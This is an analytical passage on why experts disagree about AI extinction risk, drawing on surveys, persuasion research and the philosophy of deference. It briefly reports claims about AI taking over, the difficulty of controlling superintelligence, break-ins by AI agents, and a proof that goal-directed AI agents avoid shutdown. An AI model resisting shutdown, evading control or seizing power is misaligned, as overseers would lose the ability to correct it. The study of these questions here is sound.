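The sceptics and the concerned group both expected very capable AI this century but disagreed about what would follow. The sceptics thought that important tasks would still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars, and that machines would gain physical skills more slowly than mental ones. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI but not use it widely, compared with 4% in the concerned group. Many of the sceptics didn't find their own estimates reassuring, and Gus said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

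The agreement about the year 3023 deserves limited weight, because participants stressed that they had little confidence in such distant forecasts and there is no evidence that anyone can make them well. But the table shows that the label "sceptic" covers people who expect AI to take over eventually and disagree with the worried mainly about when.

### Starting from opposite defaults

Rosenberg and colleagues think the deepest disagreements weren't about AI. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that humans would die out within a century after lasting hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned group thought it was the claim that people would go on living safely alongside something much smarter than they are, given what happened to many large animals when humans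 arrived.

A concerned participant called Teshi described the two ways of reasoning as "default-success" and "default-failure". Sceptics list everything that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply the probabilities, while worried people do the same with everything that would have to go right for it to survive.

An example shows how much depends on this choice. Suppose there are five separate issues, such as whether AI systems get bad goals and whether governments respond in time, and each has a 40% chance of going badly. If a catastrophe requires all five to go badly, its probability is 0.4 multiplied by itself five times, or about 1%. If survival requires all five to go well, its probability is 0.6 multiplied by itself five times, or about 8%, and the chance of catastrophe is 92%. Two people could agree on every individual number and still be at opposite ends of the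 debate. (Real issues aren't independent, and the truth could easily lie between all five and any one.)

The groups also differed in how far they trusted arguments with many steps. Sceptics had seen plausible theories fail before and wanted demonstrations. Worried people thought that past cases were a poor guide to an unprecedented technology, and that theory was therefore the best guide available. Each side knew that its preferred method sometimes fails. Rosenberg and colleagues don't know why people lean one way or the other, but suggest that professional training, personality and social incentives may play a part, alongside knowledge of AI.

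### The same split on a podcast

An analysis of public debate suggests something similar. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used several language models to break what guests said on Lex Fridman's podcast into chains of premises. They sorted the premises into present facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and value judgements, then looked for where optimists and pessimists contradicted each other.

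Of the 9,182 pairs of opposing arguments compared on existential risk, 82% had conclusions that nobody could consistently hold together. The figure was 37% for arguments about jobs and 26% for arguments about human relationships. The disagreements about existential risk came mostly from causal claims and forecasts, while guests who disagreed about AI companions often differed over what they valued and what counts as a real human connection.

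According to Koçak and colleagues, LeCun and Yampolskiy, one of the pairs, both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now. LeCun expects defences to keep pace with attacks, as they have with earlier technologies. He thinks that if an AI tries to manipulate people, their own AI assistants will block it as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that such control would require the most complex software ever written to run without bugs for a century or more, with no second chance after a failure. They therefore disagree about how quickly AI will advance and whether people can recover from mistakes, which is close to the objection Carlsmith raised against his own fourth idea.

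This kind of analysis shows where arguments conflict, but not why anyone believes them. Koçak and colleagues say that they study expressed reasoning, which may differ from the reasoning that produced the opinion. A guest who picked up his view from colleagues would still give reasons when Fridman asked for them. About three-quarters of the conclusions also rested partly on premises that the speaker never stated, which the language models had to fill in. Two people checked the results for thirty speakers.

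The dispute is mostly about causes and forecasts, which is good news because evidence can in principle settle those. The adversarial collaboration suggests that settling them may take a long time.

### Newcomers do move

People who have heard little about AI risk seem easier to persuade. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes and then had a 35-minute conversation with Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department, who raised counterarguments. For example, Kestin asked whether language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions for another 13 minutes.

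*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey that attendees took before and after the event. The survey used ESPAI's general question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, with an added instruction to assume that AI companies would carry on largely unimpeded. Of about 180 people in the room, 89 answered both times. Their median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the mean rose from about 51% to 57%.

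| Exposure to the arguments before that day | People | Raised estimate | No change | Lowered estimate | Average change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 24 | 1 | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | −4 points |

The remaining person had heard nothing about the subject before and also moved up.

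The trend across the first three groups is fairly clear, but the experts' result is much less so. Even if the experts had been as likely to move up as the people who had heard a great deal, there would have been about a one in twelve chance that none of the ten did. They also rated their own expertise in the arguments for AI risk, so some of them may never have built an AI system.

The study has obvious weaknesses. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote the paper, so he helped measure his own success at persuading the audience. There was no comparison group that heard a different talk. The audience had chosen to attend an event with an alarming title, and its median estimate before the talk was about ten times that of AI researchers in ESPAI. Forty people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left unimpressed. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these problems, and also that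 people may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker.

Before the talk, people who had heard a great deal about AI risk gave about the same estimates as people who had heard little. If hearing the arguments usually raised a person's estimate by twelve points permanently, the well-informed should have arrived with higher estimates. Perhaps the effect wears off, or perhaps people who read more about the subject also encounter the objections. There may also be a selection effect, since someone who knows little about AI risk but chooses to attend a talk arguing that everyone will die is probably already uneasy. After the talk, the people who had known least tended to give the highest estimates.

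The newcomers' confidence also rose more than anyone else's. They may have followed the reasoning or trusted a knowledgeable speaker who was very sure of himself. An hour is enough time for either, and we can't tell which happened because Kestin and Soares didn't ask people to explain their answers.

### Why long arguments change so little

One explanation is that people in the long projects had already heard the best arguments and had little left to learn. The Harvard results fit this, because the people who knew most changed their views least. The summaries that the sceptics and the concerned group wrote of each other's views fit it too. But this only explains why estimates don't change. If two people understand the same arguments and one of them thinks a catastrophe is 200 times as likely as the other does, something else must have caused the difference.

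Loyalty or self-image may have kept people from changing their minds. A forecaster known as a sceptic, or a researcher whose career depends on the danger being real, has something to lose by changing sides. Karger and colleagues lean towards a related explanation of the tournament, that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on distant questions because they would never be embarrassed by being proved wrong. In support, they report that people strongly convinced of AI risk made especially extreme forecasts about the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

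The overestimates suggest some bias, but the pattern in the forecasts is weaker evidence of it. Anyone who sincerely expects AI to become dangerous in a few decades will give ordinary forecasts for the next two years and alarming ones for 2100. Sceptics were just as safe from embarrassment about their forecasts for 2100, so bias could explain those too.

People do sometimes change beliefs that matter to them. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* discusses experiments in which people talked with an AI that answered their own reasons for believing a conspiracy theory. Their belief fell substantially, and the change lasted. If tailored facts can weaken belief in conspiracy theories, which many psychologists had thought almost immune to evidence, identity alone probably can't explain why careful forecasters didn't change their minds. The difference may be that nobody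 has facts about 2100 like the many that can be cited against a conspiracy theory.

Most of the results seem to arise because the available arguments don't settle the question. Participants in the adversarial collaboration couldn't agree even within their own groups about what some evidence would mean. When they considered a future in which the world economy grows by more than 15% in a single year, ten of the 22 thought this would make an existential catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Some reasoned that such growth would show that people can control powerful AI, and others that it would show how powerful AI had become. Both inferences are plausible. When the same evidence can support either conclusion, people will fall back on their starting assumptions, and two months of good conversation may not change those.

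Scholars also often change their views slightly when they collaborate with their opponents. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of participants in such projects said someone's beliefs had changed, 24% said no one's had, and 41% said it was complicated. Researchers rarely gave up their original theory, but they often came away with a more nuanced view of the problem.

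If the arguments are inconclusive, it is odd that people were so sure of their answers. One sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe at one in a billion. Someone who thinks the evidence is thin, and that intelligent people have looked at it and disagree, would normally give their opinion at least a little weight. If the median sceptic had averaged her 0.10% with the concerned group's 25%, giving theirs only a twentieth of the weight, she would have finished at about 1.3%. She actually moved to 0.12%, which implies that she gave their estimate a weight of less than one in a thousand, or about 3% if she averaged the logarithms of the odds. Trust probably matters most here. Each group could follow the other's reasoning but didn't rate it highly enough to count the other's conclusion as evidence.

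That figure can be read more generously, because the sceptics had already spent four months in a tournament with more worried experts, and some of them may have allowed for those experts' opinions before the project began. If so, the 0.10% was an all-things-considered belief from the start, and their independent impressions were even lower.

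## Are beliefs held on trust less stable?

At Harvard, people who had heard only a little about AI risk moved by about twelve points in an hour. The median sceptic in the adversarial collaboration spent 80 hours on the subject and hardly moved. This contrast fits an argument in Plato's *Meno*. Socrates says that someone who has never been to Larissa, but has the right opinion about the road, will guide travellers there as well as someone who knows the way. But he says true opinions don't stay put until a person works out why they are true. He compares them to the statues of Daedalus, which in legend were so lifelike that they ran away unless somebody tied them down.

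Suppose the travellers meet a stranger who insists that Larissa is in the other direction. A guide who knows that the road follows the river can point to the river, but a guide who heard the route from a friend has only the friend's word against the stranger's. Similarly, Omar took his 10% from a colleague, so if someone else confidently gives him a different number, he has only her word to set against theirs.

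### Thinking an argument through

The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo built a modern version of Plato's claim into their elaboration likelihood model of persuasion. Elaboration means thinking about the arguments in a message, for example by comparing them with what one already knows or by looking for flaws. People do more of it when the topic matters to them and they have the time and background to follow the arguments. When they elaborate a lot, whether they are persuaded depends on how good the arguments are. People who elaborate little may still change their minds because the speaker seems expert or likeable. The model predicts that attitudes formed by thinking through arguments will last longer and better resist counterarguments, because people have connected the claim to their other beliefs and have probably already answered some objections.

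In 1981, Petty, Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman had 145 students listen to arguments for requiring final-year students to pass a general exam before graduating. Some students believed the exam might start the following year, and others believed it was ten years off. The arguments were either strong or weak, and supposedly came from either a national commission on higher education or a class at a local high school. Students who might have to sit the exam responded mainly to the quality of the arguments, while those who would have left long before it started responded mainly to the arguments' supposed source.

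That experiment examined how people change their minds, not how long the change lasts. Curtis Haugtvedt and Petty studied durability in 1992 by comparing students who enjoy hard thinking with students who don't. An advertisement for an answering machine won over both groups equally, but two days later the students who don't enjoy hard thinking had lost more of their enthusiasm. In a companion study, both groups came to believe that a food additive was unsafe and then encountered arguments that it was safe. The students who enjoy hard thinking held on to more of their new belief. This result didn't depend on whether the additive really was unsafe, so their tendency to think hard would also have protected a mistaken belief.

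An older experiment suggests that it matters which reasons a person has thought about. In 1961, William McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis chose claims that nearly everyone accepted and had rarely heard questioned, such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal. Students rated their agreement on a 15-point scale, most of them after an attack on the claim.

| What the students met | Average agreement afterwards |
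| --- | --- |
| Neither a defence nor an attack | 12.6 |
| An attack | 6.6 |
| Arguments for the claim, then an attack | 7.4 |
| Objections to the claim with replies, then an attack | 10.3 |

A belief that people had taken on trust all their lives lost nearly half its strength to one short attack, as Plato would predict. But going over the reasons in its favour gave it almost no protection. What helped was having met objections and seen how to answer them. If AI risk works the same way, someone who has read only the case for worry, or only the case against it, could explain that case fluently and still lose confidence in it after an hour with a good critic. (The comparison is imperfect, because most AI researchers have at least heard that people disagree about extinction, whereas nobody had ever attacked toothbrushing in front of these students.)

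Critics of the model doubt that thinking about arguments and relying on experts are separate routes. Arie Kruglanski and Erik Thompson pointed out in 1999 that in the usual experiments, the information about the speaker takes up a line and the arguments take up a page, so people who aren't trying very hard naturally use the information about the speaker. When Kruglanski and Thompson made that information long and complicated, the people who used it were the ones trying hard. Omar could spend a week checking his colleague's past forecasts and asking her peers about her. He would still be deferring, but he might hold his 10% quite firmly. So the stability may come from the effort, whether a person puts it into evaluating arguments or experts.

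Another problem is that the effects may be small. In 2016, a large replication project called Many Labs 3 failed to reproduce Petty and Cacioppo's early finding that people who enjoy thinking respond more to the quality of arguments. Petty and two colleagues said the project had used a weak procedure, and they found the effect with a better one. Other researchers then ran the better procedure at nine sites with 1,219 people and found a much smaller effect. These studies tested who responds to arguments, not how long persuasion lasts, but they are a reason not to expect dramatic differences.

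Omar is also reminded of his source more often than the students in the experiments were. They heard once that a commission had written the report and never thought of the commission again, while he has lunch with his colleague every week. A belief that depends on a source can last for years if regular contact with the source keeps renewing it.

### The same 10% with more or less behind it

How firmly someone should hold an estimate is a separate question from how firmly they do. Suppose one engineer tests 10 components and sees one fail, and another tests 100 and sees ten fail. Both estimate the failure rate at 10%. If each then learns of one more failure, the first engineer's estimate rises to about 18% (two in 11), while the second's rises to about 11% (11 in 101). The second engineer would have needed ten failures in a row to reach 18%. The estimate based on 100 cases is much more resilient,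 meaning that new evidence changes it less.

If Omar hears only "10%" from one of these engineers, he doesn't learn how resilient that estimate is. When he learns of the next failure, he can't tell whether to raise his estimate to 18% or 11%. The engineer could remove this disadvantage of deference by adding one sentence about the estimate's resilience.

Researchers don't have even 10 cases of advanced AI to count, so the resilience of an estimate of AI risk has to come from the structure of the argument. That resilience can differ by the kind of news. Carlsmith's 5% is fairly resilient to news about what AI can do, because even certainty about his first premise would raise it only to about 8%. It is less resilient to news about alignment. If he came to think it 80% likely, instead of 40%, that systems which don't seek power are much harder to build than systems that do, his estimate would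 double. Someone who understands the argument can therefore tell which news calls for a strong response and which can be ignored, but someone who has only the 5% figure can't.

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn (2026) proposes that policymakers ask experts for more than the probability of a catastrophe. They would also ask how strong the evidence is that it will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

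Lohn illustrates the difference with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its sides, and one has a star while two are blank. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6, because you have seen one side with a star. Lohn calls this lower limit Belief. The chance is at most 4/6, because only the two blank sides rule a star out. This upper limit is Plausibility. If you had to name a single probability, you might say 1/3, because a third of the sides you have seen have stars. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 comes from the three sides you haven't seen.

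For AI risk, an expert would divide 100% among certainty that there will be a catastrophe, certainty that there won't, and ignorance. Lohn computes the probability of catastrophe from the first two alone. An expert who answers 25%, 75% and 0% therefore has the same p(doom), 25%, as one who answers 0.1%, 0.3% and 99.6%, although the second admits to knowing almost nothing.

These two experts' estimates also differ greatly in resilience. Suppose a modest new finding gives 10% certainty of catastrophe and leaves the other 90% open. Under Dempster's rule, one of the methods Lohn describes for combining evidence, the expert with no ignorance goes from 25% to 27%, while the expert who knew almost nothing goes from 25% to 97%. The second jump is absurd as a forecast, which is a good reason to report all three figures instead of converting them into a single probability.

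Lohn's scheme handles deference well. Suppose Omar's colleague is 20% certain of a catastrophe and 80% certain that there won't be one, and Omar considers her 30% reliable. Under the scheme, he would scale her figures down to 6% and 24% and assign the other 70% to ignorance. His probability of catastrophe is still 20%, but he has recorded that he has much less evidence for it than she does.

Lohn admits that the rules for combining experts' views can give strange and varied answers. If one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another is 20% certain, their combined Belief can be anywhere from 3% to 32%, depending on the rule and on what one assumes about the rest of each expert's 100%. Experts would also be guessing at the new figures, as they do with probabilities, but with less practice. The two extra questions still seem worth asking, because it is useful to know that an expert has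 "almost no evidence either way", and a listener can't learn that from a bare 25%.

### When a source moves

Suppose Omar gives 80% weight to his colleague's estimate and 20% to his own vague impression, and both are 10%. If she raises her estimate to 30%, his rises to 26%, because 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 10 = 26. He has learned nothing about AI except that she has changed her mind. If a friend of Omar's gives 80% weight to Omar's estimate and 20% to his own impression of 10%, the friend's estimate rises to about 23%.

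Everyone else who relies on her will move too. If a hundred people follow her as Omar does, their average rises by 16 points. If each of them had a different source, and each source moved 20 points up or down at random, each person would still move by 16 points, but most of the moves would cancel out and the average would typically change by less than two. If a hundred researchers become alarmed, or relax, in the same month, an outsider might reasonably think that something important had happened, when perhaps only one person had changed her mind.

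The people whom researchers in this field defer to do change their views. In August 2022, Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. Two months later, Clarke and McCaffary found that she was the outside source their respondents named most often. Nobody measured how many of her followers changed their estimates with her. The warnings of September 2026 were an even better opportunity to check whether people changed their beliefs together, because they reached a far larger audience at once.

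Beliefs held on trust can also be too stable. Carlsmith published his 5% estimate in 2021 and raised it to more than 10% the following year. A reader who adopted the 5% and never checked again would still be attributing it to Carlsmith long after he had abandoned it. The same can happen to someone who heard a famous sceptic dismiss the risk and missed a later retraction. A person who defers needs to keep checking the source, and few people do that for an opinion they picked up years ago.

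### Trust that discredits outsiders

Trust makes beliefs extremely stable in some groups, as Nguyen describes in his 2020 paper *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*. People in an epistemic bubble don't hear the other side, perhaps because all their friends agree with them, and meeting a good counterargument can burst the bubble. Members of an echo chamber may hear the other side constantly, but they have learned in advance to distrust everyone on it.

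Nguyen points out that if the leader of an echo chamber has warned members that outsiders will attack them with lies, each attack confirms the warning and increases the members' trust in the leader. The members may be reasoning quite well, given whom they trust. They can resist an objection because they already distrust the person making it, whereas McGuire's students could resist because they had seen the objection before.

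Either side of the argument about AI could work this way. A student on a safety fellowship might hear that critics own shares in AI companies or haven't read the arguments. An engineer might hear that people who talk about extinction are advertising their products or belong to something like a cult. When a worried employee of an AI company then gives the engineer a careful argument, the engineer can explain it away without listening to it. This is hard to avoid because some critics do own shares and some warnings about extinction do serve as advertising. Even a fair warning about a source's motives can have this effect if people apply it to everyone who disagrees.

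The participants in the adversarial collaboration don't fit the description well. They distrusted each other's judgement on one question, which is milder than believing that all outsiders are malicious. Nobody seems to have measured whether some laboratories or online groups fit it better.

Nguyen thinks people leave echo chambers more because they come to trust someone outside than because they hear better arguments. His example is Derek Black, who grew up as a rising figure in the American white nationalist movement. Matthew Stevenson, a Jewish student at Black's college, invited Black to Shabbat dinners, and after a long period of doubt Black publicly rejected the movement. This suggests that a belief held on trust may hardly change for years and then be abandoned all at once, because the person has lost the trust that supported it.

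### Knowledge that hardens a position

Reasons may hold false opinions in place just as well as Plato assumed they hold true ones. Dan Kahan, a Yale law professor who studied how people judge risks, surveyed 1,540 American adults with several colleagues. They reported in 2012 that people who knew more science and were better with numbers were more divided over climate change. More knowledge went with more concern among people with egalitarian values and with less concern among people with hierarchical, individualist ones.

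In a later experiment, Kahan and his colleagues gave people invented results for a skin cream. Of the patients who used it, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Of those who didn't, 107 got better and 21 got worse. Only 75% of users improved, against 84% of the others, though the cream looks good if one notices only the 223. People who were good with numbers more often gave the right answer. Other participants were told the same figures showed how banning concealed handguns affected crime. Both liberals and conservatives did better when the right answer suited their politics, by about 25 percentage points among people who were poor with numbers and about 45 among people who were good with them. Kahan attributed the larger gap to skilled people looking harder for a mistake when they dislike the obvious answer.

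Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand objected that such experiments mix up what people want to be true with what they already believe. Liberals and conservatives differ in both when it comes to guns, and it isn't irrational to examine a result more closely when it contradicts what one believes. In three studies published in 2021, Tappin and his colleagues separated people's political identity from their earlier factual beliefs. Identity still influenced how people judged the evidence, but the studies found no sign that it did so more among sophisticated thinkers. Sophisticated thinkers did, however, rely more on their earlier factual beliefs.

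That result makes knowledgeable people look less tribal, but no easier to persuade. If it carries over to AI, a researcher who knows the subject well will judge each new experiment partly by whether it fits what they already think about AI, whether they are worried or not. After a break-in by an AI agent, a worried expert can explain why it foreshadows worse, and a sceptical expert can explain why it was an ordinary security failure, both more ably than a beginner could. Their beliefs will look resilient, but only some of that resilience will come from the evidence. One sign that a belief does rest on evidence is that the expert revises it when something happens that they had said in advance would change their mind.

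### Has the 5% really stayed the same?

The extinction estimates in ESPAI haven't jumped around from one survey to the next, though one might expect them to if many AI researchers hold their views on trust or made them up while filling in the form. The table shows the medians that AI Impacts gives for the three waves that have published results, along with the dates that Grace and colleagues report.

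| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | not asked | 5% | 5% |
| The same, through loss of control | not asked | 10% | 10% |
| Even chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Even chance that machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |

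ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. In the 2023 survey, researchers predicted that machines would be able to do every task 13 years earlier than the 2022 survey had forecast, and that every occupation would be automated 48 years earlier. Their median estimates of the probability of catastrophe did not change.

This could be reasonable, because none of the three risk questions in the table had a deadline. Someone who thinks advanced AI carries a 5% risk whenever it arrives doesn't need to change that number just because they now expect it sooner. But many people think speed makes AI more dangerous, because it leaves less time to prepare.

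About once a month, the Forecasting Research Institute sends new questions to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which includes AI scientists, economists, people from industry and policy, and superforecasters. In May and June 2026, it asked about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's estimate of the risk by 2100 as 2% if AI progress is slow until 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. Suppose someone accepts both figures and treats slow and rapid progress as the only possibilities. If they think rapid progress is 20% likely, they should put the overall risk at 3.6%. If they later think it is 60% likely, they should raise their estimate to 6.8%, even though they still accept both of the panel's figures.

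ESPAI could easily miss a change of that size. Because people like round numbers, a researcher whose estimate rose from 4% to 6% might write 5% both times. ESPAI's other probabilities also changed little. Grace and colleagues asked three questions about whether advanced AI would set off an explosion of further progress, and only one of the medians changed between 2016 and 2023, from 50% to 60%. So the steady 5% for extinction may partly reflect how people use percentages.

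The dates are also less solid than they look. Researchers asked to name the year by which there would be an even chance of machines that can do every task gave a date 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities for fixed years implied 34. The wording alone accounts for that 17-year difference, which is larger than the 13-year shift between surveys. The shift is still real, because Grace and colleagues used both wordings each time and even the later of the two dates was closer than the combined forecast from 2022. But an estimate that depends this much on the wording can't be based on very much.

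### What a median can hide

The median can also stay the same even if almost everyone changes their mind. Suppose five researchers answer a survey, and consider two ways they might answer it a year later.

| | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dev | Eva | Median | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| This year | 1% | 2% | 5% | 20% | 40% | 5% | 14% |
| Next year, if the worried and unworried trade places | 40% | 20% | 5% | 2% | 1% | 5% | 14% |
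| Next year, if only the worried change | 1% | 2% | 5% | 50% | 90% | 5% | 30% |

If Ana and Ben swap estimates with Eva and Dev, four of the five have completely changed their minds, but the median and mean stay the same. If Dev and Eva instead become much more worried, the mean doubles but the median stays at 5%, because Chloe's estimate is still the middle one. A correlated shift could also leave the median unchanged. If a well-known alarmist doubled her estimate, her followers might all raise theirs too, but the median of the whole field wouldn't change if they were all above it already. The same is true if a sceptic lowers his estimate and his followers are all below the median.

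ESPAI can't show whether any particular researcher still believes what they believed a year before, because it compares groups of respondents and doesn't track individuals. The 2022 wave covered only 738 people from two of the six venues surveyed in 2023, so most of the 2023 respondents can't have taken part in it. Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the old and new venues had similar opinions, so the comparison between the two groups is fair.

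LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can show how individuals' answers change. In summer 2025, participants predicted how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a scale where credit cards are a 7 (a "technology of the decade"), electricity is an 8, agriculture is a 9 and the rise of humans is a 10. LEAP repeated the question in April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of people who took part both times.

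| | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| General public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The averages rose slightly, but individual answers moved more. Over nine months, 74% of participants stayed within one point of their first answer, 15% went up by more than that and 11% went down by more than that. One point on the scale is the difference between electricity and agriculture, so about a quarter of the panel substantially changed their view of AI, and most of those changes cancelled out in the averages.

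The public moved least, although it presumably relies most on what other people say. That goes against the simple idea that trust makes beliefs unstable. A belief held on trust moves when the source moves and the person hears about it, and most people weren't following AI news as closely as the panel's forecasters were. Superforecasters moved most, roughly halving their distance from the experts. They may have been responding to the same evidence as the experts, or to the experts themselves. The panel collects written reasons along with the forecasts, so someone could count how often people who moved cite a fact about AI and how often they cite another person's view.

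This question was about the size of AI's effects, good or bad, not about extinction. The panel's 2026 estimates of catastrophe have no earlier wave to compare them with, and they came too early to capture reactions to the break-ins by AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed from July onwards, or to the September warnings. The next wave, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, closed on 7 July and was about AI's benefits. If the panel repeated the catastrophe questions and also asked people whose opinion they relied on most, it could find out whether those who share a source changed their estimates together.

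### One in twenty or one in fifteen million

Estimates of extinction risk can be unstable enough to change with the form of the answer. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, describes a result the institute published in 2023. People gave a median 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 when asked for a percentage. When the institute gave examples of rare events and asked for the chance in the form "1 in X", the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller.

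The people in question appear to have been college-educated members of the public, not AI researchers or superforecasters, and the question covered extinction from any cause, so their answers don't show that AI researchers' 5% really means 1 in 15 million. AI Impacts argues against that conclusion. A researcher who thought the chance was one in a million, and felt obliged to give a whole number, would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many ESPAI respondents also gave 10% or 50%, which can hardly be attempts to express a tiny number. And people who had thought a lot about the subject should have had time to notice if their number was far too high, yet their estimates were, if anything, higher than other people's.

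These are good arguments, though the last holds only if thinking about AI makes people better at handling small probabilities, which it may not. AI Impacts also notes that nobody has shown which form of the question gives more reliable answers. Asking for a percentage draws attention to the numbers from 0 to 100. The examples in the other version included the chance of dying from a lightning strike, about 1 in 300,000, which invites people to think of something even rarer. The respondents most likely had no number in mind and took one that the question suggested.

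Milder versions of the effect may be common. Kestin and Soares had their Harvard audience choose from ranges such as 40–60%, while ESPAI's respondents typed in a number. Kestin and Soares list this difference among the possible reasons the audience's estimates were so much higher. Connacher Murphy, a LEAP researcher, replied to Bouchard that the panel is running its own tests of how question format affects answers.

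A survey could easily test this on AI researchers by asking half of them for a percentage and the other half for "1 in X", then comparing people who can explain the argument with people who can't. Someone who reached 5% by multiplying the probabilities of Carlsmith's premises would write "1 in 20" if asked for that format. Omar would write "1 in 10" because he remembers his colleague's figure. Answers would differ between formats by a factor of thousands only among people who had neither worked out a number nor adopted someone else's.

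## Should a researcher defer or form an independent view?

Lena, a first-year doctoral student, is reading a famous proof that AI agents with almost any goal will avoid shutdown. She notices that it treats all goals as equally likely, although training makes some goals far more likely than others. She had put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, largely because of this proof. If the flaw is as serious as it looks to her, she thinks the figure should be 4%. But the specialists she most respects have known the proof for years, and they still say 10%. (She could just as easily have found a flaw in a famous argument that AI is safe, and she would face the same choice.)

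### The case for modesty

Elga (2007) argues in *Reflection and Disagreement* that people who consider each other equally good judges should give each other's conclusions the same weight as their own. He imagines two friends who judge a long series of horse races without learning which horses won. Suppose that whenever they disagree, one of them is 70% confident that she is right. After 100 disagreements, she would conclude that she had been right in about 70 of them and was clearly the better judge. But all she has learned is that they often disagree, which is no evidence of her skill. She should therefore have been 50% confident each time.

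Lena and the specialists aren't equals, but Elga's rule covers that case too. Her confidence that she is right should match how likely she would have thought it, before working through the disputed question, that she would be right in a disagreement like this one. So Lena has to estimate how often a first-year student is right when she thinks she has found a hole in a proof that specialists accept. If the answer is one time in ten, her estimate of the risk should be 0.1 × 4% + 0.9 × 10%, or 9.4%. If she has checked the step three times and the specialists have only glanced at her note, she might say one time in three, which gives 8%.

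A common objection to this rule is that it would make people abandon nearly every controversial opinion. Elga replies that people have fewer equals on such questions than they think. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion, and also about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these, so she has no reason to consider Beth equally reliable about abortion. Researchers who disagree about AI risk are in much the same position, because they also disagree about how fast AI will advance and how well governments will respond. But Elga's reply lets people keep their convictions rather too easily. If the people Ann counts as equals mostly share her views already, she won't learn much from their agreement, and Beth can dismiss Ann's view just as Ann dismisses hers.

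*In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) goes further, arguing that people should give their own conviction no more weight than that of one other equally good judge, and almost none against people who have studied the subject for years. Lewis compares the amateur's opinion to a sundial, which is no use to someone who can see an atomic clock.

Much of what Lewis writes applies to Lena. After one economics course, a student may think that employers will sack anyone whose work is worth less than the minimum wage, and that this is a decisive argument against it. But a poll of 38 American economists found them fairly evenly divided on whether a minimum wage causes low-skilled workers to lose their jobs. They all know the student's argument, so they presumably know something else as well. Likewise, the assumption Lena noticed is easy to spot, so the specialists have probably seen it and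 may have a good reason to think it harmless.

If Lena has found something new, Lewis would have her predict how the specialists will react, and then tell them. If their estimates move towards 4%, she judged the strength of her point correctly, and if they hardly move, she should give it less weight. Lewis also passes on an idea for a bet, in which Lena and a doubter hire a specialist to read her note and whoever predicted the reaction wrongly pays the fee. Saying that the specialists are biased wouldn't be enough. She would have to show that she is less biased, and that this makes up for everything they know that she doesn't.

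Most experts on disagreement reject the strong form of modesty, so a modest person should apparently reject it too. Lewis makes an exception for modesty itself and admits that this is inelegant. Christensen (2026), in *Thoroughly Modest Believing*, imagines a student who comes to doubt the modest theory because better-informed students reject it, but who keeps forming her beliefs modestly. Christensen argues that this can be rational even though the student suspects it isn't.

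### The case against modesty

Kelly, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that the equal weight rule discards the evidence people started with. Suppose two people study the same evidence, which in fact makes a claim 20% likely. One says 20%, and the other misreads the evidence and says 80%. If they average their estimates, both end up at 50%. Kelly thinks the person who misread the evidence should move much further than the other, because they both still have the evidence and it supports 20%. He also describes two people who misjudge evidence that supports 30%, one saying 70% and the other 90%, and then settle on 80% after comparing notes. Under the rule, 80% is reasonable, although neither had a good reason for a high figure before they met. Researchers in a laboratory could easily make the same mistake, settling on too high an estimate of AI risk where everyone is alarmed,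 or too low an estimate where everyone is relaxed.

Kelly's own view is that the original evidence and other people's opinions both count, in proportions that vary by case. His main example is close to Lena's. A mathematician finds a valid proof of an old conjecture and shows it to her colleagues one at a time, and each independently judges it unsound. Kelly thinks she should become less confident with each rejection, since she makes mistakes and her colleagues are good judges. After one rejection she can still be fairly confident, because a valid proof is extremely strong evidence, but enough independent rejections will outweigh it.

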